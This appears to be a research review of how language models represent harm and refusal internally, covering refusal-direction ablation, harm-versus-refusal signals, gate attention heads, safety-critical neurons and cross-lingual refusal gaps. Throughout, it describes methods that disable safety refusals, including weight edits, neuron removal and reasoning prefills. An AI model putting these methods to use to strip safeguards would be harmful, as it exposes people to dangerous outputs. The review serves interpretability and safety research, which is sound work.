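### When removing a direction falls short

Removing the refusal direction works better in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson edited each model's parameters so that it no longer added the direction to the residual stream. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Since Arditi and colleagues had nearly eliminated refusal in the closely related Llama-3 8B, the remaining refusals in Llama-3.1-8B may be due to a poorly chosen direction.

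How a researcher removes a direction can even reverse the result. When Reblitz-Richardson instead subtracted OLMo's refusal direction from the residual stream at one layer, refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100. The model newly refused 33 requests and stopped refusing 17, and its replies were coherent. This partial removal changed which requests the model refused without ending refusal, so refusal that survives one kind of ablation is weak evidence of a separate route.

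In models that reason in writing before they reply, the reasoning may also affect whether they refuse. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, by supplying the start of its reasoning. The model refused all seven harmless requests it was given when the supplied reasoning treated them as harmful. When the reasoning treated harmful requests as harmless, the model answered six of ten that it normally refused, and five of the same ten in a repeat. The refusal direction weakened in the second case, but about one in five random directions shifted as far, so the change does not show that this direction determined the decision. These small samples suggest that the prompt alone does not determine every refusal in this model. A direction measured before the reasoning begins could therefore miss part of what determines whether the model refuses.

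### Separate routes or one late signal

All refusals converge at the output, where a few stock openings dominate. This would not amount to a checkpoint, because all the model's answers pass through the output. It would be more interesting if refusals converged earlier, before the network selects words. Requests about weapons, fraud and private data might activate different features that all raise one signal, which might then trigger the refusal.

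This would explain why quite different directions have similar effects when added, and why removing a mixed direction stops most refusals. It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that using up to five directions controlled safety refusals little better than using one.

Researchers could test for such a signal by holding it fixed while adding or removing the other refusal directions. If all routes to refusal pass through the signal, adding any of the other directions should not cause a refusal while the signal is held at the level typical of harmless requests. Removing the other directions should not stop refusals while it is held at the level typical of refused requests. If some routes bypass the signal, at least one direction would still cause or prevent refusals with the signal held fixed.

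A double dissociation would be further evidence of separate routes. For example, removing one direction would end refusals about weapons but not about private data, and removing another would do the opposite. Joad and colleagues found only half of this pattern, since removing their safety direction ended safety refusals but left many others. Those others might have survived only because they were stronger.

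Wollschläger and colleagues came closest to running the test with a fixed signal. When they removed one of their independent directions, some refusals stopped even though the usual refusal direction kept its normal strength. The usual direction therefore cannot be the last signal that determines every refusal in those models. A later signal still could be, but nobody has isolated one yet.

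## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

If all safety refusals do converge on one signal, that signal must depend on other information in the model. A model might represent that a request concerns poison, that an answer could hurt someone, and that it is going to decline. It could have a separate representation for each of these, or a single one for all three.

A three-stage account separates recognising harm from deciding to refuse. Features of the request, such as its subject and what the user wants done, feed a general signal that the request is harmful. This harm signal feeds a refusal signal, which makes the opening words of a refusal more probable. The 2024 work on the refusal direction dealt almost entirely with this last step and left open how a model arrives at the refusal signal.

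### Features that push towards refusal

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a write-up of a short research project, worked backwards from the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers measured the direction's strength at layer 15. They then calculated how much a small change in the activations at layer 5 would alter that strength, and compared the result with the features of a sparse autoencoder:

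g = ∂(h₁₅ · r̂) / ∂h₅, and the effect of a feature ≈ g · d

Here h₅ and h₁₅ are the activations at the two layers, r̂ is the refusal direction and d is the direction of the feature. If g were (2, −1), adding a small amount of a feature along (1, 0) would strengthen the refusal signal by twice that amount, while adding a feature along (0, 1) would weaken it.

One of their prompts asked for a strategy for hugging a person, which the model answered normally. The features with the largest predicted push towards refusal concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Features for social gestures, farewells and greetings pushed the other way. When the researchers added the sexual-content feature at the prompt's tokens, the model refused, saying it could not produce sexually explicit material. With the sexual-violence feature, it declined to plan a hug "in a harmful way". For a prompt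 about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, the features concerned death and infectious disease, and for one about getting paid by a client, they concerned scams.

The same request can therefore produce an answer or a refusal depending on how the early layers represent it. But the model answered all three unaltered prompts, so the experiment found features that can cause a refusal without explaining any refusal the model made on its own. The researchers also wrote the prompts to lie near the border and chose layer 5 arbitrarily. A commenter on the post added that the reasons given in the refusals are only circumstantial evidence, because a model may begin to refuse and then write a justification. The experiment also doesn't establish the middle stage of the three-stage account, because these features might feed the refusal signal directly, without a general harm signal in between.

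### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers found evidence of that middle stage in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose internals outsiders could not inspect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a replacement model that substitutes 30 million rarely active features for the neurons in Haiku's feed-forward layers. They could then trace which features had strengthened which others on a given prompt. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", so they traced backwards from that word.

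When a user asked directly how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activated features related to weapons. These combined with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. The request features, together with features that mark a conversation between a user and an assistant, activated a group of features related to harmful requests and refusals, which made "I" more probable.

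Another prompt was a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will write an advertisement for either product alone, but it refuses to advertise the combination because mixing them creates a toxic gas. A mechanism that reacted only to alarming words would probably miss the danger, which comes from combining two ordinary household products.

Lindsey and colleagues then looked for connections between features that hold across prompts, using 200 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. Features for particular harms, such as one for backdoors in computer hacking, mostly responded to ordinary text like that used in the first stage of training. These specific features fed general ones, which responded to many kinds of harmful request, typically in conversations with an assistant. The general features fed refusal features deeper in the network. When the researchers trained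 their features only on ordinary text, they found very few for refusal. They suggest that a model first learns about many kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects these to a general representation of a harmful request, which triggers refusal.

This is close to the three-stage account, although no stage consisted of a single feature. Several dozen features consistently influenced refusals and fell loosely into groups by meaning. Lindsey and colleagues take this to suggest something more complicated than "a single linear binary classifier". Features also do not always separate harm cleanly from refusal. For example, a later article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a "refuse and redirect" feature, which is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

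The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful cases they published capture a small fraction of what the model does. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe Claude refusing a harmless question about detecting a bomb when the question was written in an unusual way. Its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one. The traced circuit could not explain refusals of this kind, because much of the input to the harmful-request features came from parts of the computation that the replacement model does not reproduce. Such features may therefore respond to something other than harm, in this case perhaps the odd spelling.

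### Two tokens, two signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether harm and refusal are distinct. In chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last template token before the reply. The whole request is available to the model at both tokens. They chose these tokens after noticing that the models refused much less often when the template tokens after the request were missing, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at the template tokens.

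Harm and refusal usually go together, so the informative cases are the model's mistakes, namely harmful requests it answers and harmless requests it refuses. Zhao and colleagues calculated how similar each mistaken case was to the average of the refused harmful requests and to the average of the answered harmless ones:

Δ = similarity(h, refused harmful) − similarity(h, answered harmless)

Suppose a harmful request that the model answered has a similarity of 0.8 to the first average and 0.6 to the second. Then Δ is 0.2, and the activation resembles those of other harmful requests even though the model complied. If the activations at that token reflected what the model was going to do, Δ would be negative.

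In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, models' internal representations at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused. The paper also reports results for neighbouring tokens, and the grouping by harm appeared in every model only at the last token of the request.

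The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for this sorting. A model might still represent harm at the template tokens but misclassify some harmful requests as harmless there, and so answer them. Correlations cannot rule this out, so the researchers turned to steering.

### Asking whether a request could cause harm

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the last template token. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. That figure alone is not strong evidence that the model represents harm and refusal separately, because activations at two different tokens differ in many ways. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the effects on those requests did not distinguish the two directions.

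The researchers put each request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. They call this the reply inversion task, because a harmful request now requires an affirmative answer. A signal for harm should push the answer towards "Certainly", while a signal for refusing should push it towards "No".

In one example of a harmless request, a user wanted to make a cake, and the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. In a harmful example, the model normally answered "Certainly". Either subtracting the harm direction or adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No".

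Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harm direction changes how the model judges a request, whereas the refusal direction triggers refusal without reversing the judgement. The evidence is better for the harm direction, which produces "Certainly" in this task and refusals elsewhere, so it cannot simply be favouring one type of word. The refusal direction left the cake answer at "No", but "No" is also the kind of word this direction favours. The researchers confirmed in the discussion below *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the "refusal rate" in this task counts answers of "No", which are not refusals to answer. In the harmful example, the refusal direction replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The model may still have judged the request correctly, but its answer does not show whether it did.

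Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. *HARC* (2026) found separate harm and refusal directions in five model families, with the largest divergence in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it initially reversed 23%, but none in a stricter test with equal-sized directions and a random control.

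Another difficulty is that the last token of a request may be just a punctuation mark. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at that token in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the token that ended the instruction explained the measurements. Zhao and colleagues' harm direction does not necessarily have the same flaw, since steering with it changed judgements. Still, a difference in how harmful and harmless prompts end could easily be mistaken for a difference in harm.

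Zhao and colleagues report two further findings that support the separation. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests hardly changes its harm signal. They also built a classifier from the harm signal and tested it on persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered. The classifier identified 75% of these, compared with 17.8% for the judging model Llama Guard 3. Qwen2's activations therefore contained usable evidence of harm for many requests that it answered.

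These findings divide the supposed checkpoint into two signals. The harm signal is closer to a judgement of the request, but a model can have it and still answer. The refusal signal tracks the model's behaviour more closely, but it may be little more than a readiness to produce refusing words.

Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting directions lay in a low-dimensional space with one dominant direction, as one would expect if many specific harms share a general signal.

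### What the refusal signal responds to in OLMo-3

Even if a model represents harm and refusal separately, refusal might still draw on everything the model represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson examined this in OLMo-3-7B, whose developer, Ai2, has published copies saved throughout training. The study used short stories, fables and everyday moral judgements to build a "moral subspace", a small set of directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text.

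The moral subspace formed early in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its cosine similarity with its final form in the base model was 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later training left it unchanged.

Most of the refusal signal in OLMo-3 seems to come from training after pretraining. When Reblitz-Richardson compared harmful and harmless requests in the base model, the resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the finished chat model's refusal direction, an angle of about 81 degrees. Random directions matched to the spread of the activations gave values up to about 0.07, so the base model had a weak precursor. That precursor became stable during pretraining but moved no closer to the later refusal direction.

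This fits poorly with Arditi and colleagues' suggestion that safety training puts an existing representation to use. The two results come from different models and measurements, so they don't directly contradict each other. Reblitz-Richardson also measured both directions at a template token, where a base model may not gather information about harm because it saw few chat templates in training.

To find out what drives the refusal signal, Reblitz-Richardson used activation swaps between 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. The study then restricted the swaps to a growing number of moral directions and calculated the share of the full effect that remained:

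R(k) = effect of swapping k moral directions / effect of swapping everything

It measured this share for the refusal signal and for a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.

| Moral directions swapped | Share of effect on moral judgement | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding more moral directions accounts for more of the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stops growing after three. With 16 directions, 76% of what drives the refusal signal lies outside the moral subspace. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions did.

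Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm and makes little use of the model's wider moral knowledge. However, the experiment leaves two-thirds of the effect unexplained. The sample is also small. The 24% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 41%, and the interval for a related estimate of the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. The experiment measured the strength of an internal signal rather than counting refusals. In a separate test, the model refused only about 17% of requests even at the highest level of harmful intent.

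### A narrow decision site

Reblitz-Richardson measured the refusal signal at a template token just before the reply, and calls this place the decision site. The activations there vary in surprisingly few ways. The measure is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions carry an appreciable share of the variation:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one dimension. Two dimensions with a variance of 4 each give a ratio of 8² / 32 = 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 10² / 82, or about 1.2, because most of the variation lies along one dimension.

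The ratio at the decision site was 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B. At tokens within the text, it exceeded 40 in OLMo-3, 33 in Qwen and 35 in Llama. So at the decision site, a residual stream with thousands of numbers behaves as if it had roughly 8 to 15.

Both answers and refusals pass through the narrow passage just before the reply, so its narrowness alone doesn't show that it is a safety checkpoint. The token there is also the same in every conversation, which would tend to reduce variation whatever the model was about to do. The measurement does show that much of the model's information about a request is no longer easy to find at this point.

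The space has only about 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions often overlap, and a cosine suggests a connection only if it exceeds roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The cosine between the refusal and moral-judgement directions was below that level in OLMo-3 (0.10), Llama (0.08) and Qwen (0.32), although Qwen's result was less certain. These models therefore seem to represent refusal and moral judgement separately at the same token.

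### Llama is different

The finding that refusal responds to harm and little other moral content does not hold in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal appears to depend on moral content quite broadly. Swapping the moral directions in this model reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement, while a harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal.

An ablation also suggests that refusal is more separate from the model's other abilities in OLMo-3 than in Llama. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to about 60%, whereas removing random directions left it near 75%. Removing OLMo-3's refusal direction lowered the corresponding score only from 75% to 73%.

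Qwen2.5-7B fell in between. The moral directions reproduced 54% of the effect on refusal, compared with 38% for harm alone, but 19 pairs were too few for Reblitz-Richardson to tell which of the other models Qwen resembled. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational. Its refusal direction aligns better with harm (a cosine of 0.49) than with other moral content (0.13), but no swap has confirmed that harm drives refusal. Reblitz-Richardson treats OLMo-3 as the only full causal test and the other models as a check on how far its results generalise. The models differ in size, developer and training, so nobody can yet say why Llama's results are different.

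### One harm signal in six languages

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. If harm and refusal were one signal, such a model would be failing to recognise the harm. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for where this failure occurs in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and the major Indian languages that reasons in writing before it replies. They paired 100 harmful requests with similar harmless ones and translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

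Much of the difference between languages seems to disappear in the network's middle layers. A probe could identify the language of a prompt with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, the final layer. Guessing would give 17%. At layer 11, the harm directions for different Indian languages had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with one another and about 0.90 with the English direction. By this measure, the model represents harm in nearly the same way in all of these languages.

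Kompella and Mahajan derived a refusal direction by comparing replies in which the model refused with replies in which it complied. This direction was almost at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with cosines no larger than 0.10. The difference between refusing and complying also grew towards the end of the network, where the languages shared fewer experts. Of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English, five to seven were also among the top ten for each Indian language at layer 11, but no more than two were at the last layer. The researchers suggest that this may be why refusal can fail in one language while harm recognition works.

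The harm direction nevertheless influenced refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at every step of generation, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals for about 13% of the harmful requests. When they added the harm direction during a single pass through the network, its effect faded within about two layers. The direction they had derived from refusals caused a refusal in at most one of five trials, so in this model it may mostly reflect refusal rather than cause it.

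Kompella and Mahajan traced the late push towards refusal mainly to the experts in the last layer, and found that the attention heads in the same layer push against it. Weakening that layer's attention as a whole made the model refuse about half of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little damage to its fluency. Editing a few individual heads had almost no effect. They found a similar opposition in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model, but did not test whether refusal in that model depends on a signal carried through generation.

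Their conclusion that the gap between languages "is not a failure to detect harm" is slightly too strong. The harm directions point the same way, but the English one was about one and a half times as long as the others, so English requests separate more strongly into harmful and harmless. Recognition can also break down. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that, in three other models, harmful and harmless requests become hard to tell apart inside the network in some of the languages with the least training data, so a refusal signal in those languages would have little to respond to.

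## The search for a responsible head, neuron or layer

Some parts of the network must produce the harm and refusal signals, and if those parts form a checkpoint, they should be few and easy to identify. A direction in the residual stream does not show which components produced it, so researchers have also tested attention heads, neurons and layers directly. Several studies found that a tiny fraction of the network has a large effect on refusal, while others found no single part that mattered much. The studies removed different parts of the network and counted refusals differently, which explains much of the disagreement.

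### A gate head in Qwen3-8B

Frank's *How Alignment Routes* describes the most detailed search for a single component. Frank proposes that one attention head in the middle of the network, the "gate", responds to sensitive content by adding a signal to the residual stream, and that heads in later layers, the "amplifiers", strengthen this signal until it favours refusal. To find the gate in Qwen3-8B, Frank ranked the model's heads in three ways, using 24 pairs of sensitive and ordinary prompts.

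One ranking used each head's direct contribution to the output, meaning how much it adds to the gap between the scores of refusal words and answer words:

direct contribution = x · (w_refusal − w_answer)

Here x is the component's output, and each w is the set of weights the network uses to score that kind of word. If x were (2, 1) and the difference between the weights were (0.5, −0.2), the component would add 0.8 points to the refusal side. The head that Frank later named the gate ranked below 150th on this measure.

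Frank next removed the political-topic direction from each head's output in turn. Removing it from a head in layer 22 had the largest effect, reducing the refusal signal by 8.8%. The head later called the gate, in layer 17, ranked sixth, with a reduction of 1.8%.

The component ranked first only in the activation swaps. The refusal signal fell by 1.1% in the necessity test and rose by 0.3% in the sufficiency test. The component's combined score was 64% higher than the runner-up's, and a statistical test put the probability of such a result arising by chance at less than one in a thousand.

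The effect is real but very small. If two matched prompts had refusal scores 6 points apart, a swap with a 1.1% effect would close the gap by less than 0.07 points. Frank argues that identifying the gate requires all three methods together, although two of them ranked other heads above it.

The case for calling the head a gate depends more on its downstream effects. The head gives most of its attention to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on matched ordinary prompts. The amplifiers attend mainly to formatting tokens, so they do not seem to process the content again. When Frank set the gate's output to zero on 120 pairs of prompts, five of the six amplifiers weakened by 5% to 26%, and the sixth grew 10% stronger.

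Removing any head might disturb the heads after it, so Frank repeated the test with ten randomly chosen heads at similar depths. Removing these weakened the later heads by 3.9% on average and by 7.7% at most, compared with 10.5% for the gate. With only ten controls, a head with no special role would still have the largest effect of the eleven about 9% of the time.

The gate and amplifiers together contribute less than 1% of the refusal signal directly at the output. Other attention heads, spread through the network, supply most of it. Feed-forward layers supply about 23%, or about 61% when all the prompts concern one topic. Frank therefore describes the gate as a trigger for the signal rather than a carrier of it. The gate's contribution is the second largest of any head's immediately after it acts, but it falls out of the top 20 by the last layer.

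Frank does not claim to have found a checkpoint in the strict sense and writes that the circuit is "not a single point of failure". In Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, removing a single head changed none of the model's replies. In a test on 30 prompts, removing 26 heads together ended 40% of refusals. Swapping ten heads at once had 3.3 times the effect of swapping the gate alone. Frank also found a group of heads that counteract refusal, and suggests that the outcome depends on which group is stronger.

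### Political questions and harmful requests

Much of this evidence concerns political censorship. The 120 pairs used for Qwen3-8B cover 15 subjects that are sensitive in China, with eight questions on each. In one pair, the first question is what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the second is what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. This careful matching isolates the Chinese subject matter better than a comparison with random harmless prompts would, but it doesn't isolate harm, because neither question is harmful.

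Qwen3-8B also refused only about 8% of these questions: all eight about Tiananmen and one about Falun Gong. It answered most of the others factually or with a slant towards the Chinese government's position. The refusal signal that Frank traced through this model therefore comes mainly from prompts it did not refuse. It may be better described as a signal for treating a subject differently, which sometimes leads to refusal.

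The study also includes 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as one about stealing a car by bypassing its ignition and one about replacing an ignition switch. Phi-4-mini refused 99.2% of the harmful requests, so its results bear more directly on safety. The pattern in Phi-4-mini was similar but weaker. Removing the gate weakened three of five amplifiers by 6% to 16%, barely changed one, and slightly strengthened another.

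### Twelve models of different sizes

Frank then screened 12 models of 2 to 72 billion parameters from six developers. Each had a candidate gate, with necessity scores ranging from 1.0% in Mistral-7B to 8.4% in Gemma-2-2B. Only three (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B) went through the full series of tests. The evidence for the other nine comes only from the swaps.

Some head will always have the highest score, so finding a candidate in every model is weak evidence that a single head is responsible. The candidate can also change with the prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, a first search with 16 prompt pairs found one head, and a search with 120 pairs found another 14 layers later. Two search methods also produced different candidates in Llama-3.3-70B.

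Four pairs of models from the same generation allow a comparison by size. The ablation column gives the largest reduction in the refusal signal from removing any single head, in the study's own units.

| Family | Sizes compared (billions of parameters) | Largest single-head ablation effect | Necessity score of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 and 9 | 1.015, then 0.129 | 8.4%, then 1.9% |
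| Qwen3 | 8 and 32 | 0.137, then 0.105 | 1.1%, then 3.2% |
| Phi-4 | 3.8 and 14 | 1.422, then 0.083 | 3.4%, then 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 and 72 | 0.906, then 0.016 | 2.4%, then 1.3% |

Ablation had a weaker effect on the larger model in every comparison, and Frank reports a 58-fold difference for Qwen2.5. Frank concludes that smaller models concentrate refusal in fewer heads, while larger ones spread it out. If so, a single responsible head is less plausible in larger models, and the commercial models most people use are probably larger than any of those tested.

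The other models in the panel fit the trend less well. Mistral-7B had an effect of only 0.015, about the same as that of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama-3.3-70B had an effect of 0.382, ten times that of the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, although the two belong to different generations, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. Training probably matters as well as size. Successive generations of Qwen shared at most two of their top 20 heads, so a map of one version would be nearly useless for the next.

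*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) cites a study of Llama-2 in which removing a single head raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 64%. Such a head would meet the condition of a small location in that model, but Frank's results suggest that we can't expect other models to have an equivalent.

### Safety-critical units

Neurons are smaller and far more numerous than heads, so a search among them can produce very low percentages. The "neurons" in Shipman's press release for North Carolina State University come from work by Li and Kim, who pruned units of a network and sorted them by what the model lost. Units that mattered mainly for safety made up 1.3% to 1.4% of the total. The rest mattered mainly for usefulness, for both, or for neither.

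That is a small share, but it would still be more than 4,500 units in a network of 350,000. The classification also depends on what the researchers tested, because a unit that seems to serve only safety may have another function that the tests of usefulness didn't cover.

Li and Kim then tried freezing units (keeping their parameters fixed) while training the model on a new task. Such training often weakens a model's safety behaviour, even when the new data is harmless. If a few units were responsible for that behaviour, freezing them should protect it. Freezing reduced the loss of safety behaviour but did not stop it.

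Every frozen set included some or all of the "complex units", which serve both safety and usefulness and make up about 70% of the network. The experiment therefore can't show how much protection came from the 1.3% that are safety units. The method may well be useful for keeping a model safe during retraining, which was its purpose, but the evidence suggests that most of the network contributes to both safety and other things.

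### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

Liu and colleagues identified a much smaller set in Qwen3-4B, where 50 of 350,208 neurons (0.014%) strongly influence how the model declines harmful requests. All 50 are in the last fifth of the network.

To find them, the researchers ran the model on harmful prompts and on slightly altered versions of the same prompts, and scored each neuron:

importance = c × Δa

Here c is how strongly the neuron's output favours refusal words over answer words, and Δa is the change in the neuron's activity between the two versions. If c is 0.5 and the activity falls from 6 to 2, the neuron's importance is 0.5 × (−4) = −2, which means it accounts for a 2-point drop in the refusal score. A neuron whose activity changes a lot but has almost no effect on these words scores near zero.

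Removing the 50 neurons lowered the refusal score by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. The set is also sufficient in the sense defined earlier. When the researchers set these neurons to their activations from harmful prompts, the model refused all six harmless prompts they tried.

These results are good evidence that refusal depends on a small part of the model, and Unit 42's *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety* presents them that way. Unit 42 is the security research group of Palo Alto Networks, where Liu and colleagues work. Its article says that removing the 50 neurons changed the response format on 80% of 520 harmful prompts, and that refusal is located in "a thin template layer" which an attacker with access to the neural network could disable. A reader could easily take the 80% figure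 to mean that the altered model answered that share of the harmful requests.

The paper reports that the model answered three, all with disclaimers. In 296 cases (57%), the model replaced a stock refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" with a warning that the act was illegal and unethical, followed by its legal consequences. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control the form a refusal takes, not whether the model refuses. The warnings persisted even after the researchers removed 500 neurons. Unit 42 does not say how many answers were harmful, and it recommends the company's own external filters.

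In the remaining 96 cases (18%), the model neither clearly refused nor clearly complied. Some of these replies opened with the title of an article or the first lines of a story, and Liu and colleagues consider them more worrying than the warnings.

Another result in the paper fits poorly with its main conclusion. On the prompts used to find the neurons, removing those neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals (86%) into what the researchers count as compliance, compared with 0.6% on the larger set. The smaller test used only the first 60 tokens of each reply and may have counted any reply without a stock refusal as compliance. If so, most of the 12 could be warnings too. The larger test sorted replies into more categories and is the better measure of harm.

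Other details connect these neurons with wording. When the researchers measured refusal with a different opening word, only 30% of the neurons they found were the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that mattered for one word of a stock refusal were almost entirely different from those that mattered for the next. So some of the neurons the method finds help produce particular words and may have nothing to do with judging a request.

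Refusals about suicide depended on a partly different set of neurons. A separate search on prompts about suicide found a set that shared about two-thirds of its neurons with the general set. The most important neuron in the general set was not among the top 500 for suicide. After the researchers removed the general set, seven of 17 replies about suicide became clearer refusals.

The finding also depends on the model. Removing the equivalent neurons lowered the refusal score by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues suggest that normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's output, protects refusal from this kind of damage in Gemma-2. They also compared the Qwen2.5-7B chat model with its base model and found that training had not noticeably changed any of the 50 most important neurons. All the detectable changes were in the attention parameters,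 so training may have redirected signals through existing neurons.

### How much depends on the count

Phrase matching can give a similar impression in other models. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* removed sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B associated with questions about the model itself, such as requests for its instructions. Refusals of these questions fell from 100% to 35% when counted by phrase matching. A judge model found a much smaller change. Formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% of replies, but evasive replies rose from 35% to 50%, so only 10% of replies were neither.

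The same study offers partial evidence that refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model depend on different sets of features. Removing the features for questions about the model left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Removing an equal number of features associated with harm lowered refusals of harmful requests to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%.

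*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) tested a larger set of neurons in eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Removing 0.1% of the feed-forward activations cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts by more than half in six of the models. In Qwen2.5-7B the rate fell from 87% to 2%, and the researchers describe the replies as coherent and useful.

Harmfulness scores from a judge model again changed less than the refusal counts suggest, at least in some models. They rose by an average of 31% in the Qwen models but only 6% in the Llama models, even though refusals in one of these, Llama-3.1-8B, had fallen from 90% to 34%. Many of the replies that no longer counted as refusals were probably not very harmful.

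The study suggests that refusal does not always become more diffuse in larger models. Removing the same fraction of activations lowered the refusal rate from 86% to 18% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 78% to 8% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. But the same fraction amounts to more neurons in a larger model, roughly 460 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,300 in the 70-billion-parameter version, so a mechanism can be spread over many more neurons and still occupy the same share of the network.

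*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, a 2026 Apple paper by Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, makes the strongest claim. It reports finding individual neurons that can each control refusal across diverse harmful requests, in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Attention heads or feed-forward parts

Frank traced refusal mostly to attention heads, and Liu and colleagues looked only at feed-forward neurons, so each study could miss what the other found. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) examined both kinds of component in four models, including Qwen3-4B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small. It found a small set of components through which a steering direction could change refusal, then left each one out in turn and measured how much of the steering effect disappeared. Leaving out some components removed much of the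 effect, and the paper calls these critical bottlenecks.

Attention supplied most of the signal that separated harmful from harmless content. Feed-forward contributions were more spread out and sometimes worked against refusal. Components outside the selected set mostly did not produce refusal when the researchers steered them alone, which is good evidence that the selection was not arbitrary.

However, these components are bottlenecks for steering, and the network may rely on others when it refuses an ordinary request. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* found that effective steering used about half of the residual stream's dimensions. By that measure, the signal is concentrated in a few components but spread across many dimensions.

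### Layers and the case against a single part

A layer is much larger than a neuron, but it would still count as an identifiable location. The LessWrong post *refusal is redundantly distributed not localized* tested layers in Llama-3.1-8B by repeating Arditi and colleagues' experiment with two variations. It measured a refusal direction at every layer and found that the direction from layer 12 had the strongest effect.

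Removing layer 12's direction throughout the network stopped the model from refusing 97 of 100 harmful requests. Removing each layer's own direction at that layer also stopped 97 refusals, and doing the same at every layer except layer 12 stopped 98. The post concludes that no single layer is necessary and that refusal is redundant across layers.

The last test shows only that layer 12 cannot sustain refusal when the signal is removed from every other layer. One would expect this even if layer 12 were the signal's only source, because the intervention at layer 13 would remove whatever layer 12 added to the residual stream. Testing whether the network needs layer 12 would require disabling that layer alone. The post's results come from a single model and rely on keyword matching, although its author read the replies and found that the few apparent refusals in the first two tests were answers.

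Broader searches have also failed to find a single responsible part. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found no attention head or layer whose removal selectively ended refusal in the models tested, but did not test neurons or sparse autoencoder features. Reblitz-Richardson got a similar result when removing directions from GPT-OSS-20B. Removing the direction measured at the end of the prompt stopped only 4% of refusals on new requests. Removing one measured across the model's written reasoning stopped 88%, but only by making the replies incoherent.

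### Ten parts and a threshold

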